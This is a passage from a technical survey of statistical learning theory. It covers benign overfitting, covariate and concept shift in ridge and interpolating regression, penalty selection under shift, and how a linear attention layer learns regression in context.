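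Many more spectra allow benign overfitting when the number of dimensions is large but finite. Suppose the eigenvalues decay exponentially, and a little isotropic noise in the inputs adds the same small amount to each. Overfitting is then benign if d grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If it were exponentially small, too many of the decaying eigenvalues would exceed the amount added to each and count towards k.

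### A hidden ridge penalty

The minor directions also affect how well the interpolator learns the major coefficients. Let X_k be the columns of X that belong to the major directions. The minor parts of the inputs add about W to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and almost nothing to the other entries, since the inputs are nearly perpendicular. The major part of the interpolator is therefore close to

X_kᵀ(X_kX_kᵀ + W·I)⁻¹Y.

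This is ridge regression on the major directions alone, with penalty λ = W/n. In the example, the hidden penalty is 10/1,000 = 0.01, which shrinks each major coefficient by about 1 per cent.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, extend the theory to an explicit penalty λ, which adds to the hidden one. They bound the bias by a constant times

B = (λ + W/n)² · Σ_{i≤k} β*ᵢ²/sᵢ + Σ_{i>k} sᵢβ*ᵢ²,

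where β*ᵢ is the true coefficient along direction i. The sum over the major directions is the cost of shrinkage. The sum over the minor directions is the whole contribution of the signal there, because the estimator learns almost none of it.

If β* has length 1 and lies in the major directions, B is 0.0001 in the example. The earlier bound of Bartlett and colleagues allows a bias of order 0.14 for the same problem, so the later result is much sharper. The later result also shows that adding minor directions can make predictions worse. With 10 million minor directions, each still with variance 0.0001, the noise term n/R_k would fall to 0.0001, but the hidden penalty would rise to 1. The major coefficients would then shrink by half, and the bias would be about 0.25.

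When W is much larger than n times the largest minor variance, a small explicit penalty makes little difference, and a negative one sometimes helps. When the eigenvalues fall so fast that no choice of k makes W large enough, the hidden penalty is too weak and an explicit one is needed instead.

### Changing the target

Tang and colleagues ask what happens to this estimator on a different target. Write Σ_S,k and Σ_T,k for the blocks of the two covariance matrices that belong to the source's major directions, and Σ_S,−k and Σ_T,−k for the blocks that belong to its minor ones. Their theorem bounds the variance by

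cσ² · [ tr(Σ_S,k⁻¹ Σ_T,k)/n + (n/R_k) · tr(Σ_S,−k Σ_T,−k)/tr(Σ_S,−k²) ].

In the major directions, this is the trace formula for least squares with k dimensions. In the minor directions, the shift multiplies n/R_k by a ratio that equals 1 when the target matches the source.

The constant c is greater than 2 and depends on how heavy the tails of the source inputs are and how evenly the minor directions spread the noise. The theorem also requires n to be below r_k and above a threshold that grows with k, the spread of the major variances and the total penalty. This threshold ranges from order k to order k³, depending on the shift. The source and target covariance matrices can have different eigenvectors.

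If the target varies 50 times as much as the source in every minor direction of the example, the variance rises from about 0.02σ² to 0.01σ² + 50 × 0.01σ² = 0.51σ². It rises this much because there are 100,000 minor directions, even though each has a target variance of only 0.005, compared with 1 for a major direction.

The noise in the individual coefficients explains this result. In ordinary least squares, a coefficient has noise variance of about σ²/(n·sᵢ), which would be 10σ² for a direction with variance 0.0001 and 1,000 samples. In the interpolator, each minor coefficient has noise variance of about σ²n·sᵢ/W², which is only 0.001σ² in the example because the fitted noise is spread across 100,000 coefficients.

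Since all the minor coefficients are equally noisy here, the excess risk from them is 0.001σ² times the target's total variance in the minor directions. That total is 10 without a shift and 500 after the fiftyfold increase. The excess risk is the same whether the target spreads this variance over all 100,000 directions or concentrates it in a few. Only the source needs a high effective rank, which keeps the noise in each minor coefficient small. If the source's minor variances are unequal, the same amount of target variance adds more excess risk in minor directions with higher source variance, because their coefficients are noisier.

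The bias bound in the theorem is

c · B · [ ‖Σ_S,k^(−1/2) Σ_T,k Σ_S,k^(−1/2)‖ + (n/r_k) · ‖Σ_T,−k‖/‖Σ_S,−k‖ ],

where double bars again denote the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the fiftyfold shift multiplies B by 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that a larger r_k makes the bias more robust to shifts in the minor directions.

This factor is right for signal in the major directions, a little of which leaks into the minor coefficients, but it is too small for signal in the minor directions. If β* has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, along a minor direction, the interpolator sets it almost to zero. The bias is then about 0.0001 on the source and 0.005 on the target, an increase by a factor of 50 rather than 1.5. If r_k/n and the size of the shift grow together, no constant c can make up the difference. The bound is therefore safe only when the true minor coefficients,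 β*_−k, are negligible. Otherwise, their full contribution to the target error, (β*_−k)ᵀ Σ_T,−k β*_−k, must be added to the bound.

Simulations with no signal in the minor directions agree with the theory. Tang and colleagues used 10 major directions and n² minor ones, and increased the target's variation by factors of 5, 25 and 100 in either the major or the minor directions. Larger shifts raised the excess risk, but it fell roughly as 1/n in every case.

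### Ridge regression and principal component regression

Benign overfitting breaks down when the target varies as much in the minor directions as in the major ones. Tang and colleagues construct an example in which the source has variance 1 in a few directions, about 1/√n in about √n directions, and zero in all others. For large n, the source varies in fewer directions than there are samples, so the explicit ridge penalty has to provide the regularisation that the hidden one provided before.

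If the target does not vary in the minor directions, a penalty of λ = 1/√n gives an excess risk of order 1/n. If the target covariance is the identity matrix, the excess risk under the same penalty never falls below a constant times σ². A different penalty can reduce this risk, but for any λ it is at least of order min(‖β*‖², σ²)/√n.

A rough calculation explains this rate. When λ is well above 1/√n, noise in the minor coefficients adds about σ²/(nλ²) to the target error, and shrinking the major coefficients adds about λ²‖β*‖². A larger penalty reduces the first term but increases the second. Their sum is smallest when λ is of order n^(−1/4), which makes both terms of order 1/√n. This trade-off arises because ridge regression applies the same penalty to every direction, while low error on this target requires strong shrinkage in the minor directions and almost none in the major ones.

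Principal component regression treats the two groups separately. Tang and colleagues use half the data to estimate the k directions in which the inputs vary most, by taking the leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix. They then run least squares on the other half, using only the components of the inputs along these directions. The coefficients along all other directions are set to zero, so noise does not affect them.

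If the true coefficients are zero in the minor directions, the excess risk of this method is at most of order

σ² tr(Σ_S,k⁻¹ Σ_T,k)/n + ‖β*‖² (s₁/s_k)² ‖Σ_T‖ Δ².

Here Δ measures the distance between the estimated and the true major directions. It is small when s_k and s_{k+1} are clearly separated and the total source variance is not much larger than s₁. In the example, Δ² and the excess risk are both of order 1/n. The method does not need a high effective rank in the minor directions.

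Tang and colleagues tested both methods with 10 major directions, a noise variance of 0.1 and the identity matrix as target covariance. The excess risk of principal component regression fell as n^(−0.99). Ridge regression did best with a penalty of λ = n^(−1/4), where its excess risk fell as n^(−0.48). With some other penalties, its excess risk did not fall.

The comparison depends on the assumption that the minor directions carry no signal. This is hard to check with source data, because leaving out a minor coefficient barely changes the source error. If it holds, the gain can be large. In the earlier example with the fiftyfold shift, principal component regression would remove nearly all of the 0.5σ² that comes from the minor directions.

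### When more dimensions make a model more robust

A shift can also lower the error. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, assume that source and target have the same eigenvectors, and multiply the source variances by a in the major directions and by b in the minor ones. The variance then changes from about σ²(k/n + n/R_k) to about

σ² (a·k/n + b·n/R_k).

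A shift is called beneficial if the excess risk is lower on the target than on the source, and malignant if it is higher. When a and b are both above 1 or both below 1, it is obvious whether the shift is beneficial or malignant. When one is above 1 and the other below, the type of shift depends on the effective rank. The table again uses 1,000 samples and 10 major directions, with a = 2 and b = 0.1.

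| Minor directions of equal variance | Variance on the source | Variance on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.043σ² | 0.023σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.020σ² | 0.021σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011σ² | 0.020σ² |

With 30,000 minor directions, most of the variance term comes from noise fitted in those directions, so a target that hardly varies in them is easier than the source, even if its total variance is larger. A million minor directions contribute almost nothing to the error on either distribution, so only the doubled variance in the major directions matters, and the target is harder. Mallinar and colleagues saw the same reversal as they increased the number of dimensions in simulations with 60 samples and these values of a and b.

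The formula also shows which shifts extra dimensions protect against. The target's minor variances can grow by any factor well below R_k/n without their contribution becoming large, so a higher effective rank allows larger increases. Adding minor directions does not reduce the term a·k/n, because that term does not contain R_k.

The theory of Tang and colleagues is more general because it does not require shared eigenvectors, and its bias bound matches the sharp result of Tsigler and Bartlett when there is no shift. But the pattern that Mallinar and colleagues describe also appears when their own assumptions fail. They fitted linear interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the eigenvectors are not shared and the rule is not exactly linear. Blurring the test images removed variance and improved accuracy, while adding noise raised the variance in the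 weak directions and reduced accuracy.

Mallinar and colleagues also trained three-layer neural networks until they fitted their data almost exactly. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were samples, the networks responded to shifts much as the linear interpolator does. When the inputs had fewer dimensions, even the "beneficial" shifts raised the error above its level on the source distribution, and widening the networks did not change this. Most practical networks have fewer input dimensions than samples, even though they have more parameters, so linear results about d > n do not automatically carry over to them.

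Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, vary the number of parameters independently of the input dimension. Their model passes the inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, then fits a linear model to the resulting features. They let the numbers of samples, input dimensions and features grow in proportion, which allows them to calculate the limiting error exactly.

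A shift is called hard if it moves variance from the strong source directions to the weak ones without lowering the total. The double descent peak, here at the point where the number of features equals the number of samples, remains under shift. Beyond the peak, and without a ridge penalty, adding features reduces the variance component of the error. When a hard shift leaves the total variance of the inputs unchanged, adding features also narrows the gap between source and target error.

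In the same range, the target error is an exactly linear function of the source error as the number of features varies. For hard shifts the slope is at least 1, so any reduction in source error comes with at least as large a reduction in target error. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that each percentage point of accuracy image classifiers gained on CIFAR-10 tended to come with 1.7 points on a newly collected test set. The linear relation does not hold before the peak, where there are fewer features than samples.

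These results concern a different limit from benign overfitting. The ratio of samples to important directions does not grow without bound, so the error generally settles at a positive value instead of going to zero. In this limit the model can also learn only linear functions of the inputs, despite its nonlinear layer, so its benefit from extra parameters does not show that larger networks are more robust when they learn nonlinear features.

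### Transfer between interpolators

The results so far assume that the true coefficients stay the same, but under concept shift they change between training and test. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies inputs with one direction, the spike, whose variance is much larger than the rest. If the output depends on the spike differently at test time, a large enough spike makes the excess risk grow without limit, because the same coefficient error produces a larger prediction error when the spike is larger. In earlier theory, larger spikes had made overfitting less harmful.

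A few labelled target samples can correct part of such an error. Kim and colleagues propose first computing the minimum-norm interpolator of the source data, then choosing the coefficient vector closest to it among all those that fit the target data exactly. The result agrees with the target-only interpolator in the directions that the target samples span. In all directions orthogonal to these, it keeps the components of the source interpolator, where the target-only interpolator would have zeros.

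For isotropic Gaussian inputs, Kim and colleagues calculate exactly when this helps. Let n_S be the number of source samples, n_T the number of target samples, β_T the target coefficients and δ the difference between the source and target coefficients. The two parts of the expected excess risk are

bias = (1 − n_T/d) · [ (1 − n_S/d)‖β_T‖² + (n_S/d)‖δ‖² ],

variance = σ²n_T/(d − n_T − 1) + (1 − n_T/d) · σ²n_S/(d − n_S − 1),

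if the noise variance is the same in both data sets. Source samples reduce the bias as long as δ is shorter than β_T, but they always add variance. As n_S approaches d, this added variance runs into the double descent peak of the source interpolator.

With 1,000 dimensions, 50 target samples, σ² = 1, ‖β_T‖² = 10 and ‖δ‖² = 4, the target data alone give an excess risk of about 9.6. Adding 591 source samples minimises the excess risk, at about 7.6. With 900 source samples it rises to about 13, so using all the available source data would be worse than using none.

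Covariate shift can reduce the error that transfer adds. If the source covariance is α times the target covariance, with α greater than 1, the variance that the source adds falls by a factor of α while the bias stays the same. Kim and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" shift.

Kim and colleagues ran simulations with 25 target samples and three sources of 75 samples each, using differently oriented covariance matrices. Adding one of the sources made predictions worse than using the target data alone. They used cross-validation on the target samples to exclude harmful sources and averaged the estimates from the others, giving more weight to those with lower validation error. This average beat every other method they tried, including a single interpolator fitted to all the data, which did very badly under shift. They have not yet proved that cross-validation reliably identifies the helpful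 sources.

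## How much to regularise when the test distribution differs

A ridge penalty trades bias against variance, and the best penalty depends on the test distribution. With one input of variance 1 and unlimited source data, ridge regression with penalty λ returns the coefficient β*/(1 + λ), where β* is the source coefficient. Without a shift, the best λ is zero because unlimited data leave no noise to suppress. If the target coefficient is half of β*, the best λ is 1. If it is 1.25β*, every positive penalty increases the error, but λ = −0.2 gives β*/0.8 = 1.25β* and an excess risk of zero.

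### What a negative penalty does

A negative penalty favours long coefficient vectors. Along a direction in which the training inputs have sample variance s, ridge regression multiplies the least squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). With λ = −0.05, this factor is about 1.05 for s = 1 and 2 for s = 0.1. The penalty therefore increases the coefficient most where the data determine it least precisely, and it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

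The factor becomes infinite at λ = −s, so Patil and colleagues keep λ above the negative of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. When d exceeds n, they also confine the coefficient vector to the span of the training inputs. Without this restriction, a negative penalty has no best solution, because lengthening the vector in directions outside the span always lowers the penalised training error. For isotropic inputs and large d and n, the lower limit on λ is −(1 − √(d/n))². This is −0.47 with ten samples per dimension, −0.17 with two dimensions per sample, and zero when d = n.

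### When the best penalty is negative

Patil and colleagues let d and n grow in proportion. In this limit, ridge regression shrinks the coefficients on average as if it had unlimited data and a different penalty μ, which solves

μ = λ + (d/n) · average of μsᵢ/(sᵢ + μ),

where the average runs over the eigenvalues sᵢ of Σ_S. At λ = 0, μ is zero if n exceeds d. If d exceeds n, μ is positive even at λ = 0, which is the hidden ridge penalty of the previous section in a more general form. For isotropic inputs it equals d/n − 1. The excess risk on the target is the sum of

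bias = μ² β*ᵀ(Σ_S + μI)⁻¹(Σ_T + vΣ_S)(Σ_S + μI)⁻¹β*,

variance = σ²v,

shift term = 2μ β*ᵀ(Σ_S + μI)⁻¹Σ_T(β_T − β*),

and the constant (β_T − β*)ᵀΣ_T(β_T − β*), which no choice of λ can change. Here v is the variance per unit of noise, and it grows as λ falls.

Under covariate shift, β_T equals β*, so only the bias and variance terms remain. With more samples than dimensions, the bias is zero at λ = 0 and a negative λ would increase both terms, so the best penalty is never negative, whatever the distribution of the target inputs.

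With more dimensions than samples, a negative λ can undo some of the hidden penalty's shrinkage. It pays to do so if the target varies strongly along the signal. For isotropic source inputs, the best λ is negative if

β*ᵀΣ_Tβ*/‖β*‖² > t · [1 + (d/(d − n))³ · σ²/‖β*‖²],

where t is the target variance averaged over all directions and the left side is the target variance along β*. Suppose d = 2n. If σ² is 1 per cent of ‖β*‖², the variance along β* has to exceed the average by 8 per cent. If σ² equals ‖β*‖², it has to be nine times the average.

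Tuning the penalty for the target instead of the source can bring only a modest gain. With d = 2n, ‖β*‖² = 1, σ² = 0.01, and a target variance that averages 1 and is 3 along β*, the formulas give a best penalty of 0.02 for the source and −0.12 for the target. The excess risk on the target is 1.03 with the source penalty and 0.91 with the target penalty.

If β* is random and equally likely to point in any direction, the shift does not change the penalty that is best on average. That penalty is λ = dσ²/(n · E‖β*‖²), which contains neither Σ_S nor Σ_T. Cross-validation on source data, which repeatedly holds out part of the sample and measures the error there, therefore finds the right penalty for every target. Patil and colleagues caution that such coefficients are generally unrealistic.

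Concept shift can make the best penalty negative even when samples outnumber dimensions. Near μ = 0 the bias grows only as μ², while the shift term is proportional to μ. If β_T is a longer version of β*, a slightly negative μ lowers the risk. More generally, write both vectors in the eigenvectors of Σ_S. For n above d and vanishing noise, the best penalty is negative if

Σᵢ wᵢ β*ᵢ β_T,ᵢ > Σᵢ wᵢ (β*ᵢ)²,  with wᵢ = (sᵢ/(sᵢ + μ))²,

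holds for every μ ≥ 0. For isotropic inputs the weights are all equal, and the condition reduces to ρ > 1, where

ρ = β*ᵀβ_T/‖β*‖².

This number is the component of β_T along β*, divided by the length of β*. In the opening example it is 1.25. With noise, the best penalty is negative only if ρ − 1 exceeds (σ²/‖β*‖²) · nd/(n − d)². If σ² = ‖β*‖² and ρ = 1.25, the best penalty is about −0.08 with ten samples per dimension, but positive with two. When d exceeds n, Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty is negative if the signal is also strong enough relative to the noise and lies sufficiently in the high-variance directions of the source.

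Their simulations include one example of each kind, both with little noise. In one, d is 1.5n, the source inputs are isotropic and the target inputs are correlated. In the other, n is 2d and β_T is twice β*. In both, the best penalty was positive when testing on the source and negative when testing on the target.

They also ran ridge regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to predict each digit's value. They turned each image into 1,000 random features, trained on 64 images, and removed more and more digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without fours, 0 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. Removing the ones as well raised it to 1.44, perhaps because this weakened the alignment between the signal and the target inputs. Selecting test images by label can change the best linear rule as well as the distribution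 of inputs, so the experiment does not isolate covariate shift.

### Why more data can hurt

Patil and colleagues prove that the risk under the best target penalty never rises as the number of samples per dimension, n/d, grows. This holds for any combination of covariate and concept shift, if the signal-to-noise ratio and the target noise stay fixed, and it means the double descent peak disappears. The proof uses the fact that averaging the fits to many random subsamples has the same limiting risk as a single fit to all the data with a larger penalty. A large data set with a suitable λ can therefore match the risk of a smaller one. On MNIST, the risk under the best penalty fell steadily as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images, for all five test sets.

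This guarantee requires a penalty tuned for the target. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, calculate the risk when λ is the best penalty for the source, which cross-validation approximates in practice. For isotropic inputs, let a be the share of β* that the estimator recovers on average. It rises from 0 without data to 1 with unlimited data. The excess risk is the squared distance between β̂ and β_T, or

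‖β_T‖² − 2β̂ᵀβ_T + ‖β̂‖².

The product β̂ᵀβ_T averages aρ‖β*‖², and under the best source penalty ‖β̂‖² averages a‖β*‖². Hence

excess risk = ‖β_T‖² + a(1 − 2ρ)‖β*‖².

If ρ is above 1/2, the concept shift is weak and more data lower the risk. If ρ is below 1/2, the shift is strong and every additional sample raises the risk. At exactly 1/2, the amount of data makes no difference. The noise level affects how fast a rises, but not the position of this boundary. With ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1, the excess risk is:

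| Samples per dimension | a | β_T = β* | β_T = 0.8β* | β_T = 0.5β* | β_T = 0.2β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

In the last column, predicting zero everywhere is closer to the target rule than the source rule is, so learning the source rule better makes the predictions worse. With unlimited data, a penalty of λ = 4 would remove all the error, but the source data give no way to identify that value. If β_T has the same length as β* but a different direction, the shift is strong when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. If some features keep their coefficients and the rest drop to zero, the shift is strong when the remaining features account for less than half of ‖β*‖².

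When the inputs have unequal variances, the risk can switch between falling and rising as the sample grows. Nguyen and colleagues give half of the directions a tenth of the variance of the others and split the signal equally between the two groups. A moderate sample mainly determines the high-variance coefficients, and the low-variance ones need more data. If only the low-variance coefficients change at test time, the risk first falls and then, if the shift is strong enough, rises again. If only the high-variance coefficients change, a strong shift makes the risk rise first and fall later.

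A similar effect appears in image classification. Nguyen and colleagues trained logistic regression on 10,000 to 60,000 images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They split the test images into principal components and shuffled the low-variance components between images, so these components no longer carried information about the labels. When they left few components unshuffled, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate than those trained on fewer. The shuffling is artificial, but the result shows that the effect does not depend on squared error or Gaussian inputs.

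### Longer prompts under concept shift

In-context learning offers another test, because the examples in the prompt serve as the training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on about a million regression tasks in 32 dimensions. At test time, the examples in the prompt followed one coefficient vector and the correct answer to the query followed another. This differs from task shift, where the examples and the query share the same new rule. The transformer's error closely matched the formula for source-tuned ridge regression. As the prompt grew, the error fell under weak shifts but rose under strong ones.

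When the inputs had two different variances and the shift shrank the high-variance coefficients, the result depended on pretraining. Transformers pretrained on such inputs behaved like ridge regression with the penalty λbᵀΣ_Sb, which is equivalent to rescaling all directions to equal variance before applying ordinary ridge regression. Their error did not peak at intermediate prompt lengths. Transformers pretrained on isotropic inputs had a higher error peak than ordinary ridge regression would have. A transformer's effective penalty therefore comes at least partly from its pretraining data, and a user cannot set it directly in the prompt.

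### Choosing the penalty without target labels

Labelled data often come only from the source distribution. For this reason, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tunes every method on source data alone, though it notes that ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift.

Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, gives an example of the cost. The true function is a cosine curve on the interval from 0 to 1. Five sixths of the source inputs lie in the left half and five sixths of the target inputs in the right half. With 250 samples, kernel ridge regression has these excess risks:

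| Penalty | On the source | On the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

Tuning on the source selects the middle penalty, which has about 40 per cent more excess risk on the target than the smallest one. In the right half, where the data are sparse, the middle penalty flattens the curve too much. The best penalty also depends on how the target inputs are distributed. For functions of this kind, with source inputs spread evenly over the interval, it shrinks as n^(−2/3) if the target inputs are also spread evenly, but as 1/n if the target is a single point. The error at a single point is not averaged with errors elsewhere, so the best penalty must introduce less bias.

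Importance-weighted cross-validation corrects the bias by multiplying each validation error by the density ratio w(x). Sugiyama and colleagues proposed it in 2007, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). Large weights make it noisy, as they do in training. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) reports that in small samples the weighted error estimate is often too low and occasionally far too high. When the source data were a biased selection of cases, this skew led to too large a penalty on most data sets.

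Weighting the training data may be unnecessary if the penalty λ is chosen well. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) cites a 2023 result that unweighted kernel ridge regression is minimax optimal for a suitable λ if the density ratio or its second moment is bounded. That λ still has to be found.

Wang's method chooses the penalty without needing a density ratio. It uses one half of the source data to fit a candidate model for each penalty on a grid, and the other half to fit a single imputation model. The imputation model then predicts labels for the unlabelled target inputs, and the method selects the candidate whose predictions are closest to these pseudo-labels.

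The imputation model should have a very small penalty, of order 1/n, even though this makes its predictions noisy. It is fitted on a different half of the data from the candidates, so the noise largely averages out when one compares them over many target inputs. Bias does not average out, so an imputation model that is too smooth would systematically shift the selection towards candidates that are too smooth. In Wang's example, the selected candidate did about as well as one chosen with the true target values.

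The guarantee uses an effective sample size, the largest t up to n for which nΣ_S + cI − tΣ_T has no negative eigenvalue. The constant c depends on the noise, the size of the inputs and a bound on the length of β*. Up to logarithmic factors, the selected model does as well as ridge regression with the best penalty on t labelled target samples, apart from an extra error of order 1/t + 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of unlabelled target inputs. For Σ_S = diag(1, 0.01), Σ_T = diag(0.01, 1) and c = 1, 1,000 source samples give an effective sample size of only 11, because the source inputs vary little in the direction where the target inputs vary most, and good tuning cannot make up for this.

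Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, extend the method to logistic regression and to Poisson regression, which models counts. In their experiments it beat both source-only tuning and importance weighting. It needs few target inputs. By their rate, with 10,000 source samples and a first-order smooth function, about 460 are enough for a mild shift and about 22 for a shift that reduces the effective sample size to 100.

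Importance weights and pseudo-labels both assume that the relation between input and output stays the same. In the opening example, the coefficient rises to 1.25β* but the input distribution does not change, so every weight is 1 and the pseudo-labels follow the old coefficient. With unlimited data, both methods would choose λ = 0 instead of −0.2. Weill and Wang exclude concept shift from their guarantees, and Nguyen and colleagues propose no algorithm to handle it. Transfer cross-validation, as *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes it, allows the relation to change but needs labelled target data. If β* and the noise variance are both 1, it takes about 64 labelled target cases for the difference between coefficients of 1 and 1.25 to reach two standard errors.

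## How a linear attention layer learns regression from a prompt

Zhang and colleagues calculated exactly what pretraining stores in the weights of a single attention layer without the softmax, and how large the layer's error on a new prompt will be. They assumed Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ_S, task vectors w drawn from N(0, I), and noiseless outputs wᵀx.

### From the prompt to a prediction

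The layer receives the prompt as a matrix E with d + 1 rows. Each of the N examples fills one column, with the input xᵢ on top and the output yᵢ in the bottom row. The last column holds the query, with a zero in place of the missing output.

An attention layer updates each column by adding a weighted sum over all columns. Its key and query matrices determine how much weight each column receives, and its value and projection matrices determine what each column contributes to the sum. Without the softmax, only the products of these matrices matter, so Zhang and colleagues merge them into two matrices, W_KQ and W_PV:

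output = E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E)/N.

The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of the output, where the prompt had its zero.

With d = 20, the two matrices have 882 entries, of which 441 affect the prediction. Zhang and colleagues start 40 of these at zero, and they stay there throughout training. The reason is symmetry. Moving any one of them away from zero would add a term to the prediction that stays the same when w changes sign, whereas the correct output changes sign too. Since w and −w are equally likely, such a term cannot reduce the average error. This leaves a 20 × 20 block A in W_KQ and a single number v in W_PV, and the prediction becomes

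ŷ = (v/N) Σᵢ yᵢ · xᵢᵀ A x_query.

The layer compares the query with each example's input, using A to measure similarity, and adds up the outputs with these similarities as weights.

Suppose d = 1 and the prompt has inputs 1 and 2 with outputs 2 and 4. For a query of 3, the formula gives 15vA, while the correct answer is 6. The layer is right only if vA = 0.4, which is 1 divided by 2.5, the mean of the squared inputs. A prompt whose squared inputs have a different mean would need a different value of vA, but the layer uses the same weights for every prompt.

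### What pretraining stores in the weights

Let c = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ be the average product of output and input in the prompt. The layer then predicts cᵀ(vA)x_query, so training must find the matrix vA that best maps c to the task vector w. This is a least squares problem across prompts, with c as the input and w as the output, and its solution is vA = E[ccᵀ]⁻¹E[cwᵀ].

Without noise, c equals Σ̂w, where Σ̂ is the sample covariance of the prompt's inputs. It follows that E[cwᵀ] = Σ_S and E[ccᵀ] = E[Σ̂²]. For Gaussian inputs, E[Σ̂²] equals ΓΣ_S, with

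Γ = (1 + 1/N)Σ_S + (tr(Σ_S)/N) · I.

The best product vA is therefore Γ⁻¹, and on a test prompt with M examples the trained layer predicts

ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The least squares prediction has the same form as the layer's, except that it uses the inverse of the test prompt's own sample covariance instead of Γ⁻¹. The layer's weights store Γ⁻¹, an approximate inverse of the pretraining covariance, and the layer takes only the correlation between inputs and outputs from the prompt. It therefore fails when the inputs in test prompts have a different covariance.

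With very long pretraining prompts, Γ approaches Σ_S, and the layer's coefficient vector approaches Σ_S⁻¹XᵀY/M. This is the unbiased estimate from which the preconditioned estimators for covariate shift started. With shorter prompts, Γ is larger than Σ_S and the layer shrinks the coefficients. Even with endless test examples, it recovers only the fraction

s / (s + (s + tr(Σ_S))/N)

of the true coefficient along a direction with input variance s. This is close to the shrinkage of ridge regression with a penalty of tr(Σ_S)/N.

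If Σ_S = diag(1, 0.01) and N = 40, the layer recovers 95 per cent of the first coefficient but only 28 per cent of the second. Recovering half of the second would take pretraining prompts of about 100 examples. The shrinkage compensates for sampling noise in c, which makes w harder to estimate in directions where the inputs vary little.

Noise in the pretraining outputs adds σ²/N to every eigenvalue of Γ, which slightly increases the shrinkage. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) study this case for isotropic inputs in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. The best possible predictor here is the ridge solution for the prompt, and they show that the training loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's coefficient vector and that solution. The layer cannot match the ridge solution exactly, because ridge regression inverts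 a matrix that depends on the prompt, while the layer's coefficient vector is a polynomial in the prompt's entries.

### Why training reaches the minimum

Finding the best product vA is a convex problem, but training adjusts v and A separately. Suppose d = 1 and the best product is 1. Then v = 2 with A = 0.5 is a minimum, and so is v = 0.5 with A = 2. The point halfway between them has v = A = 1.25 and a product of about 1.56, so its loss is higher, which could not happen in a convex problem. Training can also get stuck when v and A are both zero, because the gradient there is zero.

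Zhang and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of prompts. They start v at a small positive number a and A at a random positive semidefinite matrix of the same size, measured by the root of the sum of its squared entries. Their proof rests on three facts about this starting point:

- The difference between v² and the squared size of A never changes during training. Since it is zero at the start, v and A always have the same size, and neither can vanish while the other grows.
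- If a² · √d · ‖Γ‖ is below 2, where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ, the starting loss is lower than the loss at zero weights. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so it cannot return to the point where it would get stuck.
- Along the rest of the path, the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant μ times the gap between the current loss and the minimum. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and it makes the gap shrink at least as fast as e^(−μt).

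With d = 20, N = 40 and Σ_S = I, the condition allows any a below about 0.54.

The non-convexity comes entirely from training both factors. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) fix the value matrix at the identity, so v is always 1. The prediction is then linear in the remaining weights and the loss is quadratic, so they can solve training exactly from start to finish, even for a finite number of prompts. Along each eigenvector of the loss's curvature matrix, the weights approach their final value exponentially at a rate set by the eigenvalue. The average curvature contains the factor 1 + (d + 1)/N, which also multiplies the identity in Γ for isotropic inputs.

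*Learning to Adapt* (2026) proves that gradient flow from a random start reaches a global minimum in a non-stationary version of the regression task. This result may depend on merging the key and query matrices, since *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in which keeping them separate led to markedly different learning trajectories.

When prompts are long and the data are Gaussian, softmax attention behaves much like linear attention. The softmax weights each column by an exponential function of its similarity to the query. Weighting Gaussian data by the exponential of a linear function only shifts the mean, and this shift is linear in the query and equals the output of linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses such a limit to compare training a softmax layer on finite prompts with training a linear layer on infinite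 prompts, where the convergence argument of Zhang and colleagues still holds.

### A gradient step with a stored preconditioner

The formula for ŷ also describes one step of gradient descent. The squared loss on the examples in the prompt is (1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − bᵀxᵢ)². Its gradient at b = 0 is −(1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so a step from there with learning rate η gives b = η · (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The trained layer has Γ⁻¹ in place of η, so its step is preconditioned.

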